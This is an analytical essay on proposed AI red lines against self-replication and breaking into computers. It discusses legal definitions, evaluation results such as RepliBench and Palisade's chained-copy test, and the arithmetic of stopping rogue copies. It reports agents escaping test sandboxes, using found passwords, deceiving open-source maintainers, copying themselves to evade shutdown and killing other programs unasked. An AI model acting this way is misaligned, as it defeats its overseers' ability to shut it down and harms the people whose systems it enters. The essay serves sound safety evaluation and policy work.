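An agent can also reach outside a sandbox without breaking it. In July 2026 Pillar Security published flaws in several companies' coding agents. In each case, Miner explains, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run. An agent that used such a flaw to reach a closed system would be breaking in, even though the trusted program carried out the last step. For people, the UK Act similarly covers acts that enable access as well as acts that obtain it.

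A full escape can cross both red lines. To keep running where its developer cannot switch it off, a system needs a working copy on hardware outside the developer's control. Making that copy is self-replication, and breaking into other people's machines is one way to get the hardware. If the system rented a server instead, only the rule on copying would apply.

A ban on breaking into computer systems largely does not cover harm that an AI system does with access it was given. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from staff vetting to AI, describes "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals". An AI system that handles a company's payments has permission to use the payment system. If it diverts money, it abuses that access without breaking in. It would break in only if it entered an area that the company had closed to it, such as the personnel files. As companies give agents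 more access, more of the possible harm will come from abuse of that access.

### When permission is in doubt

Companies pay security testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The tester may type the same commands as a criminal, and only the owner's consent makes the work legitimate. If a red line banned the techniques, or the ability to use them, law-abiding defenders would have to give up AI while criminals went on using open-weight models. The rule therefore has to depend on authorisation. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention similarly exempts tools for authorised testing from its ban on hacking tools.

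Defining a break-in by lack of permission makes break-ins harder to identify. Nobody can tell from a command whether the owner has agreed to it, and a user can falsely claim to own a network. A user may also be entitled to give one kind of permission but not another. For example, a bank's customer can let an agent log in to their account, but has no right to let it probe the bank's servers for flaws. A developer who promises that a system will never break in must therefore be able to check permission as well as control what the system does.

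Even a genuine contract covers only certain machines and methods. An agent that goes beyond them no longer has permission, and if it enters another closed system, it is breaking in. A website's terms of use are different because a public website is open to everyone and the terms only restrict how visitors use it, whereas a company's internal network is closed to outsiders and the contract gives the agent access to only part of it. A tester who uses a forbidden method on a machine the contract covers is a harder case. The tester has breached the contract, but whether this is also intrusion depends on the question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*.

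Agents do not reliably stay within the scope. In *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (Axios, 2026), Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, described an agent that had to find a hidden piece of text in a basic exercise. The agent tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting the exercise because it reasoned that the text might be accessible from the underlying system. Peña said the company had to learn to add "rules of engagement", the limits that human testers agree with a client. The attempt would count under Russell's wording but not under the World Economic Forum's, because a failed attempt gives no access.

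A more serious case arose in 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during the tests, including by trying to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. The institute could authorise attacks on its own test systems, but not on anyone else's. If someone on the project had accepted the code, that would not have counted as consent, because they would have been deceived.

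Finding a password exposed in public doesn't give an AI system permission to use it, just as finding a key in the street doesn't give a person the right to enter the house. A Physics Forums post, *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, relayed a report by WIRED magazine that OpenAI's agent had used four accounts on publicly available services during the Hugging Face attack, apparently with login details it had found on the open web. One researcher saw the incident less as an AI problem than as a failure of decades-old security practices. That is a fair criticism of whoever exposed the passwords, but it doesn't excuse the agent's use of them.

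*Van Buren* supports this answer. In a footnote that Kerr quotes, the Court noted that the Act bans the sale of passwords "through which a computer may be accessed without authorization". That ban would make little sense if anyone holding a password were automatically authorised. Guessing a password is an even clearer case, since nobody gave the intruder one. Willison (2026) noted that in May 2026 Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test, in one case by guessing a password.

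Governments break into foreign computers and will want AI to help. The World Economic Forum contributors allowed for a possible military exception to their ban on physical attacks, but none for intrusion. Neither Russell's clause nor the Beijing line has an exception for states, but the laws that apply to people do. The US Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and police work, and the official explanation of the Budapest Convention leaves conduct under lawful government authority unaffected.

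Under the working definition, a police search with a valid warrant is not intrusion, because a court is entitled to give permission in the owner's place. An intelligence agency that uses an AI system to enter a foreign ministry's network has no permission from anyone with authority over that network, so the system is breaking in even if the agency's own law allows the operation. A red line that applies regardless of purpose would forbid this. Few governments with cyber forces are likely to accept such a line, and *Red Lines*, written by a blogger, says that for warfare "the regulatory ship has sailed". Russell's sanction of withdrawing a product from the market would have little effect on a state that builds a system for its own use. It would affect a company that sells the same model to an intelligence agency and to the public, and that company would need to know whether a government order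 counts as permission.

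## Why these two behaviours are singled out

AI systems can do harm in many ways, so a regulator needs a reason to start with self-replication and breaking into other computers. One reason is the danger. A system with copies elsewhere can survive a shutdown, and breaking into computers gives it the machines and access it needs. The other reasons are about what makes a good rule. Russell and the World Economic Forum's contributors argue that ordinary people would find both acts obviously wrong, and that engineers can define and detect them more easily than "harm" in general. Russell adds that even a failed attempt reveals unacceptable intent. Developers would also have to build more predictable systems to comply. Some of these arguments are much stronger for one behaviour than for the other.

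### Surviving a shutdown

In the paper that *Red Lines* reproduces, Russell wrote that a system able to replicate itself onto other machines "can escape termination". He added that many commentators see this as a likely first step in evading human control altogether. Most other remedies depend on the ability to switch a system off. A regulator can't withdraw a product that keeps running, and a developer can't correct a fault in copies it doesn't control.

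Researchers produced a simple version of this in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They added code that warned an AI system when its user meant to shut it down, and the warning triggered the system to copy itself. The shutdown ended the original, but a replica kept running with the same code in its start-up script. The test is evidence that a copy can defeat a shutdown, but not that the system was inclined to avoid one, because the researchers had built the trigger.

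A system might copy itself without fear of death or malice. Russell told the Senate that intelligent systems can pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people, "all in the service of a given objective". Air and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents trained on long tasks. An agent is more likely to finish such a task if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and prevents people from switching it off. Air and colleagues are predicting what training will produce, and they concede that current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to copy themselves.

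The ban on self-replication has a purpose even though people already copy open-weight models freely. A copy that a person downloads normally has an owner, who chose to run it and can stop it, whereas Air and colleagues expect uncontrolled replication to produce agents that "no one owns and no one can easily shut down". The ban protects most where the developer still holds the only copy of the weights, because once thousands of strangers hold them, nobody can recall the model even if it never copies itself. It does much less against a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and releases it to spread on purpose.

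### The arithmetic of stopping every copy

The number of copies matters because a single surviving copy can start replicating again. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all *n* copies is then 0.99^*n*, which falls as *n* grows.

| Copies | Chance of stopping all of them | Average number of survivors |
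|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | About 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 0.004% | 10 |

To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, the authorities could afford to miss only about one copy in 100,000.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Russell's paper, as reproduced in *Red Lines*, gives an example from nuclear safety in which an operator's proof may assume that two tubes fail independently. A regulator could question that if the same company made both. Copies of an AI system also have a common origin, but their shared weaknesses help defenders, whereas a weakness shared by the tubes makes an accident more likely. The copies run the same weights and may all have used the same security flaw to break into computers, so one patch could protect every remaining target. One signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognise a program, might also expose many copies at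 once.

The effect can be very large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one measure has a 90% chance of stopping every copy at once. If it fails, the authorities have to hunt the copies separately, with a 90% chance of stopping each one. Their chance of stopping any given copy is still 99% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), but their chance of stopping all 1,000 rises from 0.004% to about 90%. The average number of survivors is still 10, but it now comes from a 10% chance that about 100 survive.

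Copies of an AI system may share fewer weaknesses than copies of an ordinary worm. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, who built an experimental AI worm, note that traditional worms such as WannaCry exploited predetermined flaws, so defenders could stop them by patching those flaws. The AI worm instead devised an attack for each machine it targeted, so no single patch would block every attack. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the replicas also differed in their file locations and start-up scripts, which makes it harder to write a signature that detects them. Still, every copy needs a model and enough computing power to run it, and defenders can look for both. The figures of 37% and 0.004% are therefore too pessimistic if the copies share any weakness, but defenders can't rely on the 90% figure either.

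The calculation also assumes a fixed number of copies, but surviving copies can multiply. The outcome then depends on how many new copies each one makes, on average, before the authorities stop it. If the average is 0.8 (another invented number), 1,000 copies produce 800, then 640, and the outbreak dies out after a total of about 5,000 copies, without the authorities having to catch every copy at once. If the average is 1.2, the outbreak grows until it runs out of machines.

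Copies could spread before a company notices them. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they contrast this with the 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, which is the median reported by the security firm Mandiant. The replication times don't include finding a vulnerable machine, because the researchers had told the agents which one to attack.

### Rogue replication

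In 2024 METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, named the whole scenario "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, METR treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, citing METR, explains that they are distinct because other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks, whereas replication lets AI systems operate "beyond human control and oversight".

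METR had earlier described a similar threat as "autonomous replication and adaptation", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own threat models. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), these models have three main components: acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement. Their concepts differ, but all include self-replication as a core capability. That agreement somewhat supports Russell's choice, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped using replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

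The danger of rogue replication depends partly on whether the copies improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts evolutionary pressure, with copies that hide better, earn more money or resist interference replacing the rest. But evolution requires heritable differences, and exact copies of the same weights have few. To evolve, the copies would have to retrain themselves, or at least pass different instructions and notes to their successors. Otherwise, defenders would face many similar opponents, and a single countermeasure works best when opponents are similar.

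The scenario is likely only if a system can copy itself, has access to its weights, can find hardware and avoid detection, and has some goal or order that leads it to do all this. In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged that models could not yet robustly deploy working copies of themselves, but that the remaining barriers might be overcome within a few generations. By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, had reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. They expected small models to match that ability by the end of the year.

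Lack of ability is therefore a much weaker barrier to self-replication than it was, although the test networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. Access to the weights remains a barrier for closed models. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier system would have to smuggle out its weights or recreate them, and might then need specialised hardware to run. They also warn that a system could lower this barrier by training a smaller model to imitate it. Open-weight models don't face this barrier, so whether they replicate depends largely on whether the model or its user has a reason to start the process.

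### The cost of hardware

The high cost of running copies may be the best practical reason to doubt that they would spread far. Air and colleagues put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour for the two processors that their largest open-weight model needed, and at $1 to $2 for the single processor that ran the smaller ones. One copy of a smaller model would therefore cost roughly $700 to $1,500 a month, and 1,000 copies would cost about a million dollars a month. A system would have to earn or steal that money, and the rental company could cut off its access.

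An AI system that breaks into other people's computers doesn't have to rent any to run its copies, which is why intrusion matters so much to the argument about self-replication. But it needs computers with suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable.

Zhou and Freeman therefore asked whether copies could run without such machines. They studied cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. In one demonstration, described in 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers themselves split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes that cost $55 each. The model ran on this $825 of hardware, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token email would take more than 20 minutes.

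The Chinese news site also gives the researchers' estimate for an AI worm as large as Kimwolf, a criminal network that controlled more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Such a worm could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined output would only equal that of about 40 H100s, the Nvidia processors used in data centres. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour.

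The hardware objection is right that two million stolen devices would give a rogue system less computing power than many companies rent. It is much less convincing about whether the system would survive, because there would be no central machine to switch off and few owners would notice a slow TV box. Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to take days to double its numbers. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reported that Anthropic wants people to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

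### What breaking in adds

Intrusion can give a system passwords, money and a route to further machines, as well as hardware. A closed model may also need to break in to reach its own weights, which the developer keeps behind access controls. But banning intrusion would not prevent every form of self-replication, since a system could also rent a server.

Intrusion would deserve a rule even if no AI system ever copied itself, because the World Economic Forum contributors' concerns about property rights, privacy and national security would still apply. By contrast, they wanted to ban self-replication because it undermines human control and can amplify harm, although a copy that sits idle on a rented server has not yet hurt anyone.

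Intrusion could be very costly. *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Respondents estimated the damage from worms if widely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, the tools that take advantage of security flaws. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

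These opinions come from a pilot survey and concern people who use AI to write worms. They support a strong rule against AI systems that help with break-ins, but they are poor evidence about systems that break in on their own initiative, which Russell's rule also covers.

### An obvious wrong and a clear line

Russell wanted rules that an ordinary person would find obviously reasonable. His reasons, in the paper that *Red Lines* reproduces, are largely political. A regulation that did not seem obviously reasonable would struggle to win support, and it would be harder to justify making developers prove that they comply. The blogger who reproduced the paper objected that ordinary people would wrongly find many industrial jobs "horrifyingly dangerous". That is a good reason not to let public opinion set technical safety standards, but Russell was using public opinion to choose which acts to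 forbid first.

Most people will easily see that breaking into other computers is unacceptable, since they already know that burglary is wrong. Self-replication is less obviously wrong. People copy software every day, and someone who has never thought about shutdown may see nothing wrong with an AI system copying itself. The problem becomes clear only when they learn that the system made the copy without permission, on a machine where the system's owner may be unable to stop it. Campaigners who want public support for a ban on self-replication will have to explain this.

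Russell also argued that words such as "safety" and "harm" are too vague for regulation, because the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour depends on context. If the line is clear, engineers can check whether a system has crossed it, developers can try to prove that no input will make it do so, and monitoring software can raise an alarm after release. An automatic alarm needs an exact definition, which may cover only some of the acts a reasonable person would condemn, but a human investigator can apply that broader standard. For self-replication, software might report any transfer of a model's weights to an unapproved machine, while an investigator decides whether a model manipulated an employee into taking the weights out of the company.

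The late discovery of a new kind of attack, which Russell warned about, matters more when the break-in leads to copying. After an ordinary data theft, the victim can still repair the system and seek compensation, and a regulator can withdraw the product. But if the intruder has used the delay to install working copies of itself, it is too late to stop them by withdrawing the product.

Copying produces signs that defenders can watch for, including large file transfers and unusual use of processors. But Air and colleagues point out that both are routine wherever people run AI models, and that their agents used several methods to move the weights. Investigators may therefore not get the evidence in time, even though a break-in or an unauthorised copy is easier to recognise than "harm" once they have it.

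### The three criteria

The World Economic Forum contributors set three criteria for a good red line. Clarity means the behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation does severe harm and clearly conflicts with social norms. Universality means the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times. The contributors admitted that some entries on their list, such as weapons advice and defamation, fall short. They didn't score each entry, so the ratings below are a judgement based on their reasons and Russell's.

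| Behaviour | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Good, if the rule specifies who can authorise a copy | Moderate, because the danger needs explaining | Good |
| Intrusion | Good, except where permission is in doubt | Strong | Good for private actors, weak for states |
| Defamation | Moderate, because the law has grey areas | Moderate to strong | Weak, because definitions differ between countries |
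| Advice on weapons of mass destruction | Weak | Very strong | Good |

Weapons advice is hard to define because its effect depends on who receives it. The same answer may be useless to a beginner and unnecessary for an expert, but decisive for someone in between. Russell proposed that a user should be no more capable of deploying a weapon after the conversation than before, but to apply that test, a developer would have to know what each user could already do. A tester can look for a running copy or an unauthorised login without knowing that.

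Defamation depends less on the reader's skill, but the law on it varies by country. *Red Lines* describes a system that summarises the day's news, including senior officials' false attacks on other people. Whether the system may repeat those attacks could depend on the country and on how it presents them. Whether an unauthorised login is acceptable depends much less on such differences, although intelligence agencies make exceptions for themselves.

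The criteria measure how well a rule would work, not how dangerous a behaviour is. Helping someone build a biological weapon could be far worse than reading a stranger's email, even though the email case is easier to investigate. Self-replication and intrusion are good places for a regulator to start, but scoring high on these criteria doesn't make them more urgent than weapons advice.

### What an attempt reveals

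Russell's reason for forbidding failed attempts at self-replication was that they show unacceptable intent. The same reasoning applies to break-ins.

An agent's intent is hard to infer when copying itself could be part of an ordinary job. In the load-balancing test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, an agent that copies itself may only be trying to provide enough capacity. In a harsher version, an automated process keeps shrinking the service to reclaim resources. A copy would then protect both the service and the agent, so an observer couldn't tell from the copy alone which one the agent was trying to protect.

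A regulator can act on an attempt without settling what the agent intended. If an agent tries to make a forbidden copy and a firewall stops it, the agent's own limits have already failed. Airlines investigate near misses for a similar reason, without first showing that a pilot meant to crash.

Intent still matters when choosing a remedy. An agent that copies itself because a user ordered it to has agreed to something it should refuse. One that copies itself after being told not to has a more serious fault, and one that also hides the copy gives the strongest evidence of the intent Russell had in mind. The developer might correct an ambiguous instruction quickly, but a model that conceals its actions may need to be retrained or withdrawn.

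### Better engineering

Russell and the World Economic Forum contributors wanted red lines that developers could not satisfy with a simple output filter, a program that blocks forbidden text. A filter can catch some insults or recipes, but it may miss an agent copying itself through a series of commands that each look harmless. The contributors expected compliance to require monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability. Russell hoped this work would also help developers better understand how to predict and control their systems, which would have benefits well beyond preventing the two forbidden acts.

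The paper in *Red Lines* acknowledges that access controls and encryption could make copying much harder. A developer could therefore guard against self-replication by locking the weights away from the model, without learning anything new about how the model behaves. The public would be safer, but the rule would have improved the developer's security more than the design of its AI. Intrusion has no equally easy solution, because an agent that uses the internet for its work can reach other people's computers. The ban on breaking in is therefore more likely to produce the research that Russell wanted.

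Russell also wrote that the language models of the time could not be shown to comply with such rules. Applied strictly, the requirement would have kept them all off the market. He answered that regulators don't accept difficulty as an excuse from the makers of medicines or nuclear plants. That position is consistent, but the rule's effects would depend on how much proof regulators demand. Requiring near certainty could remove useful products that would never have broken into another computer, while requiring only a few passed tests would do little to change how companies build their systems.

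### Systems too capable for the rule

Such a rule might not constrain a system far more capable than people, which could find a way to gain power that its designers had not thought to forbid. Russell himself told the Senate that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services online and hire people to carry out tasks. A system could do a lot of damage in these ways without copying itself or breaking into anything.

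The rule, however, binds the developer, who must show that a system will stay within the limits before selling it, so it doesn't depend on whether the system would obey the law. If the developer can't show that a very capable system will stay within them, it can't be sold. The objection is therefore a reason to apply the rule strictly.

This reply works only if the evidence is sound. Russell warned that more intelligent systems may deceive people to achieve their objectives, and a system that can deceive its testers could pass a test by behaving well while they watch. It could also act before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. A ban that applied only at the point of sale would not prevent this, so developers would have to meet the same limits during training and testing.

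## Tests of whether a model can copy itself

Researchers test self-replication by telling an AI system to copy itself and recording how far it gets. This measures capability, and finding out whether systems copy themselves without an order requires different experiments. Outside a laboratory, a system would have to find a suitable machine, gain access to it, copy its weights to it, start a working copy and keep that copy running. In most published tests, the researchers did some of this work in advance, so a high success rate may only mean that the test left out the hard parts.

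### Copying to a machine within reach

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first well-known test of the whole copying process. The team claimed in the title of its 2024 paper that AI systems had passed the "self-replicating red line". The researchers connected open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families to a harness and told each system to replicate itself. The systems succeeded in 50% to 90% of trials, according to Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*.

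The title drew criticism. One critic called the demonstration crude because the systems had only copied themselves to another file system in about 30 steps, mostly by writing code and typing commands, which language models already did well. The team had also run few trials. The critic accepted that the systems had copied their weights and harness and had changed their approach after errors, but this fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation.

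The title's accuracy depends on which red line the team meant. The Beijing statement rules out AI systems that can copy themselves without human approval and assistance. The researchers told the Fudan systems to copy themselves but did not help them, and the systems could presumably have taken the same steps without approval, so the title's claim is fair under that wording. Under the working definition, the systems did not replicate themselves, because the researchers had authorised every copy and controlled the machines.

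The team's second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covers many more models. The researchers built 32 systems from 32 open-weight models and gave each ten trials. They left out closed models because a copy would still depend on the developer's servers and stop if the developer switched them off. Each system had to create a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device "which it has access to". It had to log in, transfer the files, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial counted as a success only if both then answered requests. The target was a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate machine, and the system didn't have to get past any defences to reach it.

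Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once. The smallest model to do so had 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 10% of its trials. The rate was 70% at 123 billion weights. Only models with an average score above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models, copied themselves.

Ten trials are too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 40% for one success in ten, and about 40% to 89% for seven. Ten failures also do not prove that a system cannot copy itself, because a system that succeeds in one try out of five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Some of the other 21 systems may therefore have been able to copy themselves. The general pattern that larger and more capable models do better is more reliable than any single percentage.

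The researchers then made the task harder by including targets that lacked software tools, had restricted network access or had too little disk space. At least one system still copied itself under such conditions. Some agents also shut down other programs that were in their way, though nobody had asked them to. Shutting down programs on a hospital's server could cause harm even if the copy never ran.

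These results seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models and concluded that the risk of self-replication was minimal. The Fudan researchers pointed out that the models they tested ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. They also complained that neither company had published enough detail about its harness for others to repeat the tests. But the two companies had tested skills separately, while Fudan tested one complete task in which the target was a machine the model could already access. A model that is good at installing software on a machine it can log in to may still be unable to obtain a machine of its own.

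### Testing the parts separately

In April 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that includes the steps Fudan left out. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and covers four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as computing power from a rental company
- getting model weights out of the place where the developer keeps them
- setting up a working copy on new hardware
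- keeping the copy running there for a long time

Black and colleagues reported results for five leading models. (The AI Security Institute wrote in its summary that it had tested seven and charted the best five.) Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded on many components of it and were improving rapidly. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating rental companies' websites. They struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep access to them. One of the harder tasks, "Recursive Replication", required an agent to put copies of itself on a network of machines and tested whether a copy could then do the same.

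The best-known result is that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

For *p* = 7%, the chance of failing all ten times is 0.93^10, or about 48%, so pass@10 is about 52%. A model can therefore score above 50% on a task that it fails 93% of the time. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which they may not be. If a model fails because it lacks some knowledge, it will probably fail all ten times for the same reason.

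Pass@10 is a sensible measure if a system can try again without consequences, but much less suitable if the first failure alerts someone. Suppose replication takes four steps and a system has a 7% chance at each. It would complete all four about 7% of the time (0.52^4) with ten tries per step, but only about once in 42,000 attempts with one try per step. A regulator who wants to know how much danger a RepliBench score indicates would have to know how many failures the defenders will overlook.

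The AI Security Institute warned that even a model that passed every component task might not be able to replicate from start to finish. One reason is that small chances of failure at each step add up, as the calculation above shows. A model may also lose track of a long job or complete one step in a way that makes the next impossible, and separate tasks don't test for either problem.

A low score isn't entirely reassuring either, because a system may not need every component. An agent that can't rent a server may be able to break into one. And if a model's weights are on a public website, an agent running on that model doesn't have to steal them.

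The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues' summary of its December 2025 trends report. Given the institute's warning, the 60% figure does not measure the chance that a model could copy itself onto a real company's servers.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026 Palisade Research published a test that combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. Air and colleagues gave an agent one instruction, to break into a target machine and install a working copy of a model there, and then left it alone. Over more than 1,000 runs, they tracked four milestones for the break-in and four for the copying. The last was a replica that answered requests.

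In runs where the model did not refuse the task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working replica 81% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B both reached 33%. Among earlier models, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, released that August, succeeded in none.

Because the closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, their success rates measure how well they can install a model. Air and colleagues present these rates as an estimate of how often open-weight models will succeed once they catch up with closed ones.

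For the same reason, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B tied on different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install a model with more than four times as many weights as Qwen3.6-27B. The two models also had different harnesses. With Qwen, one agent broke in and handed the copying to a sub-agent, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 had only 36 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

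The milestones show that almost all of Claude's improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced 2 working replicas. Claude Opus 4.5 broke in on all 37 of its runs and transferred the weights in 32, but produced only 6 working replicas. Claude Opus 4.6 broke in on 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working replicas. Breaking into these easy targets was largely a solved problem by mid-2025, and the difficulty was getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine.

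Once Qwen3.6-27B had control of the target, it produced a working replica in 16 of 28 runs, or 57%. In Fudan's tests, where the model was given access, an older Qwen model of similar size succeeded 70% of the time. The two tests used different harnesses and software, so the comparison is rough, but the rates are close enough to suggest that neither result was a fluke.

Some failures were due more to the set-up than to the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained control of the target in 30 runs but started a copying sub-agent in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues report that after that point, runs typically failed because a transfer timed out or the model filled its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The researchers had not tuned the harness or trained any model for the task. Someone who did both could probably get higher success rates from the same models.

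The targets, however, were much easier than most real ones. Air and colleagues designed each with a single, easily exploited flaw, no firewall for the web application and no software to detect intruders. Each application also held login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely expose. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that such environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". O'Reilly still considered the research valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to comments repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

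O'Reilly's objection applies mainly to the break-in. A firewall would not make it harder to install a model on a machine that an agent already controls, and models improved most at that step. Monitoring could interrupt the copying too, but the experiment had none, so it does not show how often an agent would finish before someone noticed.

### Counting the refusals

Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable in a test of capability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. But readers may take "81%" to mean that about four out of five orders produced a copy. The last column of the table gives the share of all runs, including refusals, that produced one.

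| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
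| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes little difference to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused only 4 of 40 orders. It more than halves GPT-5.4's figure, putting that model well behind Qwen3.6-27B. A regulator applying Russell's rule would count GPT-5.4's 46 refusals in its favour and its other 36 runs against it, because in those runs it accepted an order to break into a machine and copy a model there. However, the researchers owned the targets, and some prompts presented the task as a security exercise or as research, so agreeing was not always clearly wrong.

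The figures for all runs are also less stable than they look, because they depend on the mix of wordings the researchers happened to use. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of orders against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. A person who wanted a copy would try again after a refusal, so the rate that excludes refusals is the better guide to what a determined user could achieve. The rate that includes them is a rough guide to how much the model resists.

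### A chain of three copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a replica could make further copies, at first in stages. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed a replica, started an attack on a second target from that saved state, and then did the same with a third. With Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of runs against the second target and 6% of those against the third produced a working replica, again excluding refusals. Each stage began from a working copy, so these are rates for single steps, and the chance of completing all three in a row would be much lower.

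The researchers then ran a chain without stopping between steps. They rented four machines from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights and harness there, and passed on the original instruction. Its replica attacked the third machine, and the replica there attacked the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. Each target had a different kind of flaw, and the instruction contained no code for exploiting them.

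The distances are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had arranged for each machine to reach the next one under the same name, so the agents never had to search the internet for a victim. The result is also a single successful chain, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. If each step worked a third of the time, as in the main test, and the steps were independent, a chain of three would succeed about 4% of the time. Even so, the chain shows that a replica can work well enough to produce another. A year earlier, leading models had struggled with tasks of this kind in RepliBench.

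Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, drew a much larger conclusion. He told The Guardian, as Futurism reported, that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" before long, because it could get its own weights out and copy itself to thousands of computers. The chain gives some support to the prediction about copying, at least for weak targets with suitable processors. It doesn't support the prediction about getting weights out, since the open-weight agents could read their own weights from the start and the closed ones never obtained theirs.

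### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's replicas needed the kind of processors found in data centres. Zhou and Freeman investigated whether a replicator could run on household devices instead, and published their results on Anthropic's website on 12 October 2026. They ran a model on the linked TV boxes, which they had set up by hand, and carried out two experiments in which an agent did the work.

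The first tested whether a small model could install another model on unfamiliar hardware. An agent with 9 billion weights succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, the agent was Qwen3.5-9B, it installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the hardware included a small Nvidia circuit board, a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card. Each needs different software, and people who install models by hand often lose hours to incompatible versions and memory errors.

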